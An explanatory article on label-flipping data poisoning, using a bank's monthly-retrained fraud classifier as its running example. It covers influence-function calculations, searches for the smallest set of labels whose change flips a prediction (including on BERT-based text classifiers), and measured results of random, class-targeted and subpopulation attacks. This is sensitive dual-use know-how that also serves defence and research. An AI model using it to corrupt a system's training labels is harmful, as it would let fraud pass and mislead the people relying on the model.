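# Data poisoning through changed training labels, and how it differs from membership inference, model inversion and adversarial inputs

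## How models learn from labels and why they are retrained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data, the past cases from which a computer builds the model. The attacker changes, adds or removes some of those cases so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In many systems, each case comes with an answer, called its label. For example, a bank's files mark past card payments as "fraud" or "legitimate". Label flipping is data poisoning that changes only the labels.

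Three other attacks do not change the training data. In an adversarial input attack, someone alters an input at the time of use so that an unchanged model gets it wrong, as when a thief splits one large purchase into several ordinary-looking ones. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Model inversion means using a model's outputs or internal numbers to reconstruct features of its training data.

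Label flipping remains a risk as long as a model's owner keeps training it on new labels. For example, a bank might screen card payments for fraud with a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, and retrain it each month on newly labelled transactions.

### Fitting a model to labelled payments

The bank's data form a table, laid out as in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*. Each row is a record of one payment. The last column holds the label, and each of the others holds a feature, such as the amount, the time, the type of shop or how much the customer usually spends. Real systems use many features. Radar, the fraud screen of the payments company Stripe, uses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

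A model is a formula that turns a record's features into a prediction, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. With two features, a very simple fraud model could compute

score = w₁ × amount + w₂ × hours since the card's last payment + b

and then squeeze the score into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of fraud. The parameters are w₁, w₂ and b. A neural network may have millions of them. A decision tree has a series of questions instead ("is the amount above €400?"), and its parameters are the choice of questions and the thresholds in them.

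Training searches for parameters that make the model's predictions agree with the labels. The loss measures how much they disagree. In one common version, the loss is −ln(p) for a record labeled "fraud" and −ln(1 − p) for a record labeled "legitimate", where p is the model's estimated probability of fraud. The computer adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all records as small as it can. For a payment that the model currently scores at p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 if the label is "fraud". If the same payment is labeled "legitimate", the loss is about 2.30, some twenty times as much, and training will shift the parameters to lower the score of this payment and others like it.

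The bank also has to pick a cut-off, say 0.5, above which it blocks a payment. The combinations of features that score exactly at the cut-off form the decision boundary. In the two-feature model, this is a straight line across a chart of amount against time, with blocked payments on one side and approved ones on the other. Changing the parameters moves the line.

A model can match its training labels closely and still do badly on new payments, so the bank tests it on records that were not used to train it. The bank splits its data into a training set, which it uses to fit the model's parameters, and a test set, which it holds back to measure the model's performance. Because payment habits change over time, a fair test uses payments made later than those in the training set.

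Accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model. The Fraud Detection Handbook notes that fraud typically makes up well under 1% of transactions, and Stripe puts it at about 1 payment in 1,000. At that rate, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. Fraud teams therefore look at recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

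A test score measures how well a model's predictions agree with the test labels. If label flipping has put the same false labels in both the training set and the test set, a damaged model can score well. A trusted test set prevents this, because its labels are independently checked and its records are kept out of training and out of the attacker's reach.

### Why one round of training is not enough

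Payments change after a bank has fitted its model. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied about 1.1 million transactions that the bank BGL BNP Paribas had handled over 5.6 years. They built a stand-in for the bank's classifier. Without retraining, its score varied between 0.52 and 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, and it tended to fall after a peak partway through. A difference of 0.01 in this system corresponded to about 3,000 transactions.

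Two kinds of change cause such drift. Sometimes only the mix of payments changes, for instance when the bank takes on a new type of customer. What distinguishes fraud from legitimate payments stays the same, and the old model may still work. In other cases, the distinction itself changes. If thieves switch from large purchases to small ones, for example, a payment that would have been correctly labelled "legitimate" last year should now be labelled "fraud".

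The bank can notice the first kind from the features alone. It generally cannot detect the second kind without new labels unless the mix of payments shifts too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) draws this limit from earlier work on drift. The bank therefore has to keep adding new labels to its training set, which gives anyone who can change those labels repeated chances to alter the model.

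Organizations choose how often to retrain partly out of habit. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) describes retraining on a fixed schedule as the de facto industrial standard. In Dasari's simulations of models that stay frozen between retrainings, accuracy after the data had changed differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule. But he had to drop a public fraud dataset from the study because the model's performance had not consistently suffered, even though 190 of the dataset's 428 features had shifted. Some monthly retrainings are therefore probably unnecessary, but they still take in new labels.

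New labels also take time to affect a model. Fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. At BGL BNP Paribas, a label typically took 10 days to arrive and a new model took another 28 days to check and deploy, so a payment could not influence live decisions until 38 days after it happened. The bank had ruled out continuous updating because its security policy bars feeding live data to a model without manual checks. In a system like this, a false label has no effect for weeks, which gives the defender time to find it but also means that any resulting errors appear long after the label was introduced.

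### Starting from scratch or from the current model

The bank can retrain the model in two ways. It can start with fresh parameters and fit them to the whole training set, both old records and new. Or it can load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the current parameters, and continue training, perhaps mostly on the latest month's records.

Cost often determines whether a model is retrained from scratch or updated from an earlier version. Stripe says that training Radar took under two hours after a redesign in 2022, so retraining it from scratch is not a great burden. Netflix has tested a large neural network that composes a user's whole homepage, and training it from scratch every day would be too expensive at the company's scale. *GenPage* (2026) describes a compromise in which Netflix periodically does a large training run on a long stretch of history and, between those runs, updates the model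 daily from the previous day's checkpoint. Each update mixes the newest data with a sample of older data so that the model keeps what it has already learned.

Continuing to train an existing model can also give a worse model than starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a collection of photographs, continued training it on the full collection, and compared it with a network trained on the full collection from the start. In one set-up, the continued network classified 51.7% of new images correctly and the fresh one 56.2%. In a related comparison, the two fitted their training images equally well. For logistic regression, which includes the two-feature fraud formula, the gap was under one percentage point.

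Ash and Adams found that shrinking the old parameters towards zero and adding a little random noise before continuing training closed most or all of the gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test of training on half the data and then all of it, and again found that rescaling or partly resetting the parameters could match a fresh start. However, the best way to continue training varied from task to task in *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026).

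For label flipping, the choice matters in two further respects. The first is dilution. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a month and an attacker changes 50 labels in the latest batch. If the bank retrains from scratch on a year of data, the poisoning rate, meaning the share of all training records that the attacker has changed, is about 0.0004%. If it continues from the checkpoint on the latest month alone, the rate in that update is 0.005%, twelve times as high. (Both figures are tiny, and both understate the matter, because frauds are so rare. If all 50 were frauds, they are 5% of the month's 1,000.)

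How the bank retrains also affects clean-up. If it finds the false labels, corrects them and retrains from scratch, their effect is gone. If it continues from the current checkpoint, training starts from parameters that the false labels have already shifted, and the shift may persist until later training undoes it. To avoid this without starting from scratch, the bank would need a checkpoint from before the attack, which means keeping old ones.

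Retraining can make a model worse even without an attacker. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a fraud model at eBay whose training data covered only payments that earlier filters had approved. They tested updates on a small group of payments approved regardless of score. Even a cautious round of continued training lowered recall by 7.69 percentage points at equal precision, and full retraining lowered precision by 41.73 points at equal recall. On a public benchmark without that mismatch between training and test data, full retraining slightly raised precision at equal recall. If a bank's model gets worse after its monthly update, false labels are therefore only one of several possible causes.

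### Honest errors and deliberate changes

Training data contain false labels even when everyone involved is honest. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a working fraud system in which investigators check only a few payments a day. Any payment that nobody disputes within a certain number of days enters the training set as legitimate by default. If both the system and the cardholder miss a fraud, it is therefore labelled legitimate.

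Now suppose that an attacker gets into the bank's files and changes the label on the same payment from "fraud" to "legitimate". The row has the same features and label in both cases, so it contributes the same amount to the loss. Nobody can tell from that record alone which of the two happened.

Honest errors and an attack can produce the same number of false labels, but they differ in how those labels are distributed. Suppose 50 of the month's 1,000 frauds are labeled "legitimate", and 60 of the 1,000 were gift-card purchases. If the errors are honest and fall more or less at random, about 3 of those 60 will have the wrong label, and the other 57 will still move the decision boundary to the right place. An attacker who wants gift-card fraud to pass can make all 50 changes among those purchases. Only 10 of the 60 then keep the right label, so most of the training evidence about gift-card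 fraud is wrong.

Cardholders presumably overlook small charges more often than large ones, so honest mistakes also cluster, and a cluster of false labels does not prove intent. An attacker can also scatter changes to look like carelessness, though this usually makes the attack less effective. To determine whether the changes were deliberate, the bank needs evidence from outside the table, such as a log of who changed which label and when.

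### Questions that describe an attacker

Security researchers specify what kind of attacker they mean before asking whether someone can poison a model, because the question is otherwise too vague to answer. They usually use the vocabulary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

An attacker may be able to change the training records, their labels, the model's parameters, the program code or the inputs at the time of use. Some attackers can only send queries to the finished model. In label flipping, the attacker can change only the labels. For example, a dishonest clerk in the bank's disputes department can close a complaint as unfounded but cannot rewrite the payment.

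Poisoning therefore happens before or during training, while adversarial inputs, membership inference and model inversion target a model already in use. Regular retraining makes this distinction less clear, because attackers can study a model in use and then poison its successor. Vassilev and colleagues list real cases of this, including large-scale efforts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. In each case, the attackers acted after the system's first release and relied on it continuing to update itself.

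Attackers also differ in what they can see. A thief who tries out stolen cards sees "approved" or "declined". An employee may see the exact fraud score. The disputes clerk may see nothing until the next model goes live, and so has no quick way to tell whether the changes worked.

Researchers also classify attackers by what they know about the system beforehand. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the type of model, its settings and, once training is over, its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

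Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless. A targeted attack aims to change predictions for chosen records, a chosen class or a chosen group, ideally while everything else looks normal. In membership inference and model inversion, the attacker wants information and doesn't need to change the model's decisions.

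An attacker's control over the labels and knowledge of the model can vary independently. The clerk can change labels but may not know what kind of model the bank runs, whereas an analyst may know the model in detail and have no access to the labels. Many experiments give the attacker control over the labels and full knowledge of the system. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably defend the white-box assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case, but a success rate from such an experiment is not an estimate of what the clerk could do.

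## How a few changed labels alter a retrained model

Changing a label replaces one term in the average loss that training minimises, so retraining produces slightly different parameters. A short calculation can estimate the difference without retraining the model.

### Replacing one term in an average

Write θ for the full list of the model's parameters, N for the number of training records, and ℓ(x, y, θ) for the loss on a record with features x and label y. Training minimises

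average loss = (1/N) × the sum of ℓ(x, y, θ) over all N records

If an attacker changes one label from y to y′, the term ℓ(x, y, θ) in the sum becomes ℓ(x, y′, θ). The other N − 1 terms stay the same.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, is a list with one number per parameter: how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, because otherwise a small step in some direction would still lower the average. Changed labels upset this balance. At the old parameters, the gradient of the average loss is now

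g = (1/N) × the sum, over the changed records, of [∇ℓ(x, y′, θ) − ∇ℓ(x, y, θ)]

Retraining moves the parameters until the gradient is zero again. How far they must move depends on how curved the average loss is. The Hessian, H, is a table of that curvature: it gives the change in each entry of the gradient when each parameter changes a little. A small shift Δθ in the parameters changes the gradient by about H × Δθ. Setting g + H × Δθ to zero gives

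Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹ × g

Here H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts a gradient into the step that cancels it. A short step is enough where the loss curves sharply. The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient to reduce the loss.

To get the effect on one prediction, such as the fraud probability p of a particular payment, multiply Δθ by the sensitivity of that prediction to each parameter and add up the results:

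Δp ≈ ∇p · Δθ

Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning. Koh and Liang gave a formula for the effect of replacing one record with an altered copy. They pointed out that it also works for labels, even though a label can't change by a small amount, because weight can move gradually from the old version of the record to the new one. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) extended the formula to sets of changed labels.

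### Twenty-one labels in 100,000

Suppose 200 of the bank's 100,000 transactions are gift-card purchases from one online shop, and 120 of those are labeled "fraud". The model's prediction for these purchases depends on a single parameter, which affects no other transactions. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of fraud labels, so the model gives each of these purchases a fraud probability of 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank blocks them all.

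An attacker now changes 21 of the 120 fraud labels to "legitimate". After retraining, the probability is 99/200 = 0.495, and the bank approves every purchase in the segment. (Changing 20 labels would leave it exactly at the cut-off.)

The influence formula comes close to this answer. The segment's parameter is the log-odds of fraud, ln(p/(1 − p)), which starts at 0.405. Each record adds p(1 − p) = 0.24 to the curvature, so the 200 records add 48. Each changed label adds 1 to the summed gradient. The two factors of 1/N cancel, and the estimated shift is −21/48, or about −0.438. That takes the log-odds to −0.032 and the probability to about 0.492. The true shift is −0.425, so the estimate is about 3% too large. The formula for one prediction gives a change of 0.24 × (−21/48) = −0.105, which is exactly right in this example because the probability is the share of fraud labels.

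The poisoning rate is 0.021%. If the original labels were correct, the old model correctly blocked 120 of these purchases and wrongly blocked 80. The new one correctly allows the 80 but misses all 120 frauds. Overall accuracy on similar payments falls by 40 in 100,000, or 0.04 percentage points. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which measured an attack on a whole class of vehicle sounds, notes the general limit that losing a class entirely cannot reduce accuracy by more than that class's share of the data.

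Recall shows the damage much better. If the 100,000 transactions include 500 frauds, the bank now misses an extra 24% of them. But if the bank tests both models against the altered labels, the new model gets 101 of the 200 purchases right and the old one gets 99, so the attack looks like a tiny improvement.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Honest labeling mistakes can far outnumber deliberate changes and still do less harm. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes two standard models of false labels. Under random noise, each record's label flips with a fixed probability. Under malicious noise, chance determines only which records an adversary may tamper with, and the adversary then picks the label, taking earlier choices into account. The clerk in the disputes department has more freedom than that adversary because the clerk also picks the records.

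Suppose a tenth of all the bank's labels are wrong at random, which makes 10,000 false labels. In the gift-card segment, about 12 of the 120 fraud labels turn into "legitimate", and about 8 of the 80 legitimate ones turn into "fraud". Most of these errors cancel, so the segment has a net loss of only four fraud labels. Its probability falls to about 0.58, and the bank still blocks the purchases. The count might vary by chance by another four or so in either direction, which is far too little to cross the cut-off. The attacker's 21 changes all move the same parameter in the same direction, so none of them cancel.

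*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a more general proof that, with unlimited data and uniformly random false labels, the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best for the clean data. The proof requires a loss function with a particular symmetry, which the common loss used here lacks. The conclusion still holds in the gift-card segment, because random errors would have to reach 50% before the expected share of fraud labels fell to one half.

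But errors cancel out only if they go both ways, and in fraud data they often don't. The working system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described labels every missed fraud "legitimate". If all errors go in that direction and are spread evenly over the bank's 500 frauds, about 88 errors would affect the gift-card segment as much as the attacker's 21 changed labels.

Random errors also reduce the number of labels an attacker needs to change. With 10% of all labels wrong, the segment holds about 116 fraud labels, and 17 chosen changes are enough. With 30% wrong, nine are enough. Until the attacker acts, the bank's decisions on the segment are the same in all these cases, so their accuracy doesn't reveal the increased vulnerability.

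### Which records move the model most

In the simple fraud formula, a record's gradient is (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability of fraud and y is 1 for "fraud" and 0 for "legitimate". Changing the label from "fraud" to "legitimate" turns (p − 1) × x into p × x, which adds x to the gradient whatever the value of p.

This makes relabelling stronger than deletion. A fraud record that the model already scores at 0.95 has a gradient of only −0.05 × x, so deleting it has little effect. Changing its label has about twenty times the effect of deleting it. In the gift-card segment, where the model is less sure, an attacker would have to delete 41 fraud records to match the effect of 21 false labels.

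How far a changed label moves the parameters depends on the other records. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring their "resistance", which is high where thousands of payments have similar features. An unusual payment has few similar records to limit the effect of a false label, and statisticians say that it has high leverage. One changed label moves the fraud probability by half a percentage point in a segment of 200 payments and by ten points in a segment of 10. To be useful to the attacker, the record must also affect the same parameters as the payment the attacker wants to get through.

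The starting point matters too. If 190 of the 200 purchases had carried fraud labels, the attacker would have needed 91 changes.

The effect of changed labels also depends on class size. The attacker's 21 labels are only 0.021% of the data, but 4.2% of the bank's 500 frauds and 17.5% of the frauds in the segment.

A more flexible model gives the attacker finer control. If the model had no separate parameter for the shop and grouped its 200 purchases with 1,800 others, also 60% fraudulent, the attacker would need to change 201 labels instead of 21. The bank would then start approving all 2,000 purchases, which it would be more likely to notice. A decision tree, by contrast, might group just five payments, three of them fraudulent, so that one false label would reverse the majority.

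Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that helps to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, has two opposing effects on the attack. It adds to the curvature, so each false label moves the parameters less, but it also pulls the parameters towards zero before the attack begins. For a rare kind of fraud, this pull can help the attacker. Suppose the rest of the fraud formula gives these purchases a log-odds of −5, a fraud probability of 0.7%, and the segment's parameter has to raise it from there. If a mild penalty of half the square of that parameter is added to the summed loss, the segment's fraud probability starts at about 0.57 instead of 0.60, and 16 changed labels are enough for the attack to succeed.

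### The smallest set that flips one prediction

The gift-card example is easy because all 200 records are interchangeable. In a real model, every record has its own effect, and trying all possible sets of labels would take far too long. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used influence functions to search for small sets quickly. They mainly wanted to help people contest automated decisions by showing which training labels a decision depended on, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use the same method.

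The algorithm starts from a fitted logistic regression and one test record. For every training record, it estimates how much switching its label would change the test record's predicted probability. It sorts the training records by this estimate, starting with those that would move the probability most towards the opposite prediction. It then adds up the estimates in that order until the total is large enough to move the probability across the cut-off, and returns the records it has counted. If the total is never large enough, it returns nothing. On a laptop, the search took between 19 and 300 milliseconds per test record.

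(The parameter formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign that belongs in front of the inverse Hessian. The versions in Koh and Liang and in Warnecke and colleagues have it.)

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on one table of loan data and four collections of text. They represented each text either by which words it contained or by a list of numbers from BERT, a language model. For each set of training examples the algorithm found, they switched the labels, retrained the model and checked whether the prediction had changed.

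| Data | Training records | Test records with a set found | Test records flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 61% | 49% |
| Film reviews, words | 6,920 | 100% | 72% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 6,920 | 100% | 73% |
| Essay grades, words | 11,678 | 77% | 40% |
| Essay grades, BERT | 11,678 | 76% | 39% |
| Hate speech, words | 9,632 | 99% | 87% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 9,632 | 99% | 86% |
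| Tweets, words | 18,000 | 100% | 75% |
| Tweets, BERT | 18,000 | 100% | 68% |

In the paper's table, retraining confirmed that relabelling training points flipped the prediction for between 39% and 87% of test records, depending on the data. This does not support the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction". The body of the paper more carefully says "usually". The 2% limit is also doubtful, since the sets of points to relabel for film reviews averaged 138.5 records, or 2.0% of the training data.

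Still, the sets were small, averaging 67 records for the loans (0.3%) and 49 for hate speech (0.5%). Sets of records to delete, found by a comparable method, were about five to eight times as large on those three collections, which is consistent with changing a label having more effect than deleting a record. Some high-confidence predictions also depended on only a few labels, so a bank can't assume that a payment scored far from the cut-off is safe.

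In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly switched a growing share of the training labels. Accuracy did not noticeably decline with up to 30% of the labels switched, but the number of further changes needed to flip a prediction clearly fell, the same loss of margin as in the gift-card segment. After deliberately switching 1,000 labels in the hate-speech data, they found a harmless sentence, "We will never forget their heroism", that the model classed as hate. The algorithm traced the mistake to a single mislabelled training text.

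All this assumes a white-box attacker. On the other hand, the algorithm doesn't guarantee the smallest set of label changes, so a better search might need fewer. Establishing the minimum requires a proof. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) constructs such proofs for neural networks.

### Why some predicted flips fail

The formula uses the curvature at the old parameters, but the curvature changes as the parameters move. With 21 changed labels, this caused very little error. Now suppose that 180 of the 200 gift-card purchases carry fraud labels, so that the model starts at 0.90. Each record then adds only 0.09 to the curvature, and the log-odds estimate is that 40 changed labels are enough to cross the cut-off. In fact, 40 changes lower the probability only to 0.70, and 81 are needed to bring it below 0.5. As the probability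 falls towards 0.5, each record's contribution to the curvature rises towards 0.25, so each further change has less effect on the log-odds.

Yang and colleagues add up changes in probability rather than changes in log-odds. The sum is exact in the one-parameter segment, but not when records share thousands of parameters.

The algorithm returns a set as soon as the estimated total crosses the cut-off, which leaves almost no margin for such errors. If the estimate is even slightly too optimistic, the prediction does not change after retraining. Picking the records with the largest estimated effects probably makes this more likely, because it favours records whose effects the formula overstates. An attacker could compensate by changing some extra labels, so the confirmed flips in the table are not an upper limit on what is possible.

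A prediction may be unsafe even if the algorithm finds no set of label changes that flips it. Switching every training label in a two-class logistic regression turns a predicted probability of p into 1 − p, so with a cut-off of 0.5, some set of changes always flips the prediction, although that set may be very large. The algorithm found no such set for 39% of the loan records because its estimate fell short.

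Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, had studied the same question for deletion. They improved the search by updating the parameters after each round and estimating again. The improved search found sets for fewer test records, but more of those sets worked. For film reviews represented by words, it found a set for 78% of test records, and retraining confirmed essentially all of them. This suggests that re-estimation would help with relabelling too, though it would require more computation.

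Deleting records introduces an additional error into the estimate. In logistic regression the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so changing a label doesn't alter it at the old parameters. Deleting a record removes part of the Hessian, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. In the original gift-card segment, the log-odds estimate is 49 deletions, but 41 are enough. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same kind of underestimate in logistic regressions on images, text and sound. It was worst when there were few records relative to the number of parameters, or when regularisation was weak. Dividing each record's estimate by one minus its leverage score removed most of the error.

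A defender can look for false labels by estimating which deletions would change the model most, but these estimates can be wrong. In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a picture of a car labelled "Truck" to the training data, and the ordinary formula understated the effect of removing it. The effect of deleting a group of records is even harder to estimate. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that the effects of deletions don't simply add up even in ordinary linear regression. Deleting several near-identical records together can change the model much more than the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of other records cancel out. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes cases in which one outlier hides the effect of another. The effects of label changes do add exactly in ordinary linear regression, because the fitted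 parameters are a linear function of the labels.

The effect of a chosen set of records is also harder to predict than that of a random set. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed deletions from an idealised logistic regression. Once the number of deleted records, k, exceeds the number of parameters, the error of the influence estimate grows roughly as k to the power 1.5 for random sets, and can grow as k² for the worst possible set. Warnecke and colleagues' bound for changed features also grows with the square of the number of records, but shrinks as regularisation gets stronger. Neither result is about labels, but both involve the shifting curvature that causes problems when labels change.

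### Deep networks

Logistic regression with a little regularisation has a single best set of parameters, and retraining on the same data finds it again. Retraining a deep neural network, which has many layers of parameters, can produce different parameters from the same data, because the result depends on the random starting parameters and the order in which the network processes the records.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a range of possible models and study how a change in the data shifts that range. In a small artificial example, they found a record whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. If an attacker chooses false labels to push one payment just below the cut-off, the labels might therefore work in one month's retraining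 and fail in the next.

There are other reasons to distrust the formula here. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises three findings by Bae and colleagues: the starting parameters can affect the outcome more than the data do, practitioners usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and a term commonly added to make the Hessian invertible changes the quantity being estimated. A bank that briefly continues training from a checkpoint faces the first two problems. *IMU* (2025) reports tests by Basu and colleagues in which the estimates often failed to predict the result of retraining, and their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation.

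More recently, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate a slower, usually more accurate method that follows a record's effect through every step of training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) made that kind of calculation exact for large models. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the records, so that only the data could make a difference, and removed random 1% subsets of the training data. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

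The calculation requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures need adjusting first. It takes about as much computation as a training run for each prediction studied, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on MAGIC, but the result covers any set of removed records. Ilyas and Engstrom tested random removals and controlled the randomness of training. An attacker chooses the most damaging label changes and usually can't control the random numbers used in the bank's training program, so a correlation of 0.96 does not predict how often such an attack would succeed.

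Estimates of influence that need less computation are still used for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these estimates identify the right training examples. They trained pairs of models similar to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only one model in each pair was trained on text containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, so the researchers could verify which text the model had learned it from. The examples that the estimates ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. Someone using such a ranking to trace a bad prediction back to false labels should expect that some of the top-ranked records did not cause the error.

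## What random, targeted and optimised label changes achieve

An attacker who knows nothing about a model can still change labels at random. A better-informed attacker can concentrate the changes on one class or one group of records, or search for the labels that would do the most harm if changed. Researchers measure the effect by changing labels, retraining the model and testing it on correctly labelled records.

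### Random changes

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each collection. They then picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random, gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, and retrained three kinds of model.

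The first model was logistic regression. The second was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also separates classes with straight boundaries but is trained to leave a wide gap on either side. The third was a random forest of 100 decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the training data, with the prediction decided by a vote among the trees. The table gives their accuracy on the test images.

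| Data | Model | No false labels | 5% false | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
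| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

For logistic regression on digits, 400 false labels caused 48 more mistakes on the 2,000 test images, and 1,600 false labels caused 141 more. The random forest's accuracy never fell by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Random errors mostly cancelled out in the gift-card segment because 200 records shared one parameter. The linear models had larger losses because there is much less averaging, so individual false labels affect the fit. Logistic regression on these images has 7,850 parameters, one for each pixel and class plus a constant for each class, and only 8,000 training images. In the random forest, a false label mainly affects the trees grown from a sample containing that image, and mainly their predictions for images that closely resemble it. The other trees usually outvote them.

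Khan and Abusaqer ran each test with a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little. An accuracy near 70% on 2,000 test images has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. This probably explains why the SVM did slightly better on clothing with 20% false labels than with 10%. The seven-point fall for logistic regression on digits is much too large to be due to chance.

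Yang, Xu and Yu found that switching labels at random can do less damage on other data. Either way, an attacker who changes labels at random must change many of them to do damage. A clerk at a bank that handles a million payments a month would have to change 50,000 labels to reach even the 5% rate.

### One class: trucks relabelled as cars

Targeting a rare class should require far fewer label changes. *Poisoned Acoustics* gives an example using about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% (about 260) are trucks. A small neural network learned to distinguish six kinds of vehicle from spectrograms, which are pictures showing how loud each pitch is over time. After 48 truck labels were changed to "car", the retrained network classed an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

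The study describes this as corrupting 0.5% of the data, but the 48 labels were a much larger share of the trucks. Only about 182 truck recordings were in the training set, so 26% of them had false labels. (If the other classes were split in the same way, the poisoning rate was nearer 0.7%, because 0.5% is the share of all the recordings, including those held back for testing.)

That still leaves about 134 correctly labelled trucks, nearly three for every false label. A near-total collapse is possible if trucks sound so much like cars that the thousands of car recordings, together with the false labels, lead the model to classify trucks as cars. But some of the study's other figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation.

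The study reports changing 192 truck labels in the strongest version of the attack, which is more than the number of trucks in the training set, and does not explain how. If every truck had been relabelled, the network would have had no examples labelled as trucks, yet it classed 95.7% of test trucks as cars, the same share as after 48 changes.

The unchanged accuracy is also suspicious. If the original network had recognised most trucks, failing to recognise 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to about 85%. The study attributes the lack of a drop to variation between training runs but does not measure that variation.

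A simpler explanation is that the original network already got most trucks wrong. Classing every vehicle as a car would be right 84.4% of the time, and the original network was only 3.2 points more accurate. Trucks and trams make up 9% of the recordings, so the network must have missed many of the rarer vehicles or misclassified many cars. The study reports that the original network classed "≈0%" of trucks as cars, but not what share it classed correctly, so it could have mistaken trucks for buses, for instance.

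In a variant of the experiment, a white square was added to the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks. The retrained network then classed 94.87% of test trucks as cars, whether or not they carried the square. The study concludes that the false labels alone caused the errors, but the result would look the same if the network had never learned to recognise trucks. The test set also probably held only 39 or 78 trucks, since 94.87% is 37 out of 39.

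Changing a quarter of a rare class's labels may well do serious damage. But without the original network's results on trucks, this experiment is weak evidence that 48 changes can stop a network from recognising a class.

### One group within the data

An attacker may target a group that has no label of its own, such as gift-card purchases from one shop. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can't see the training data or the model's parameters but has similar data to practise on. The attacker picks a group, takes some of its members from the practice data, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set. This is data poisoning but not strictly label flipping, because it doesn't change stored labels.

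The researchers tried two ways of picking a group. One used recorded attributes, such as education, race and sex. The other ran the practice data through a neural network and sorted the records into 100 clusters that the network represented in similar ways. Clusters usually worked better, probably because the model could already tell them apart from other records. On a collection of photographs, the attack lowered accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters by an average of 32.7 points when the clusters were based on the network's last layer, and by 18.7 points when they were based on raw pixels.

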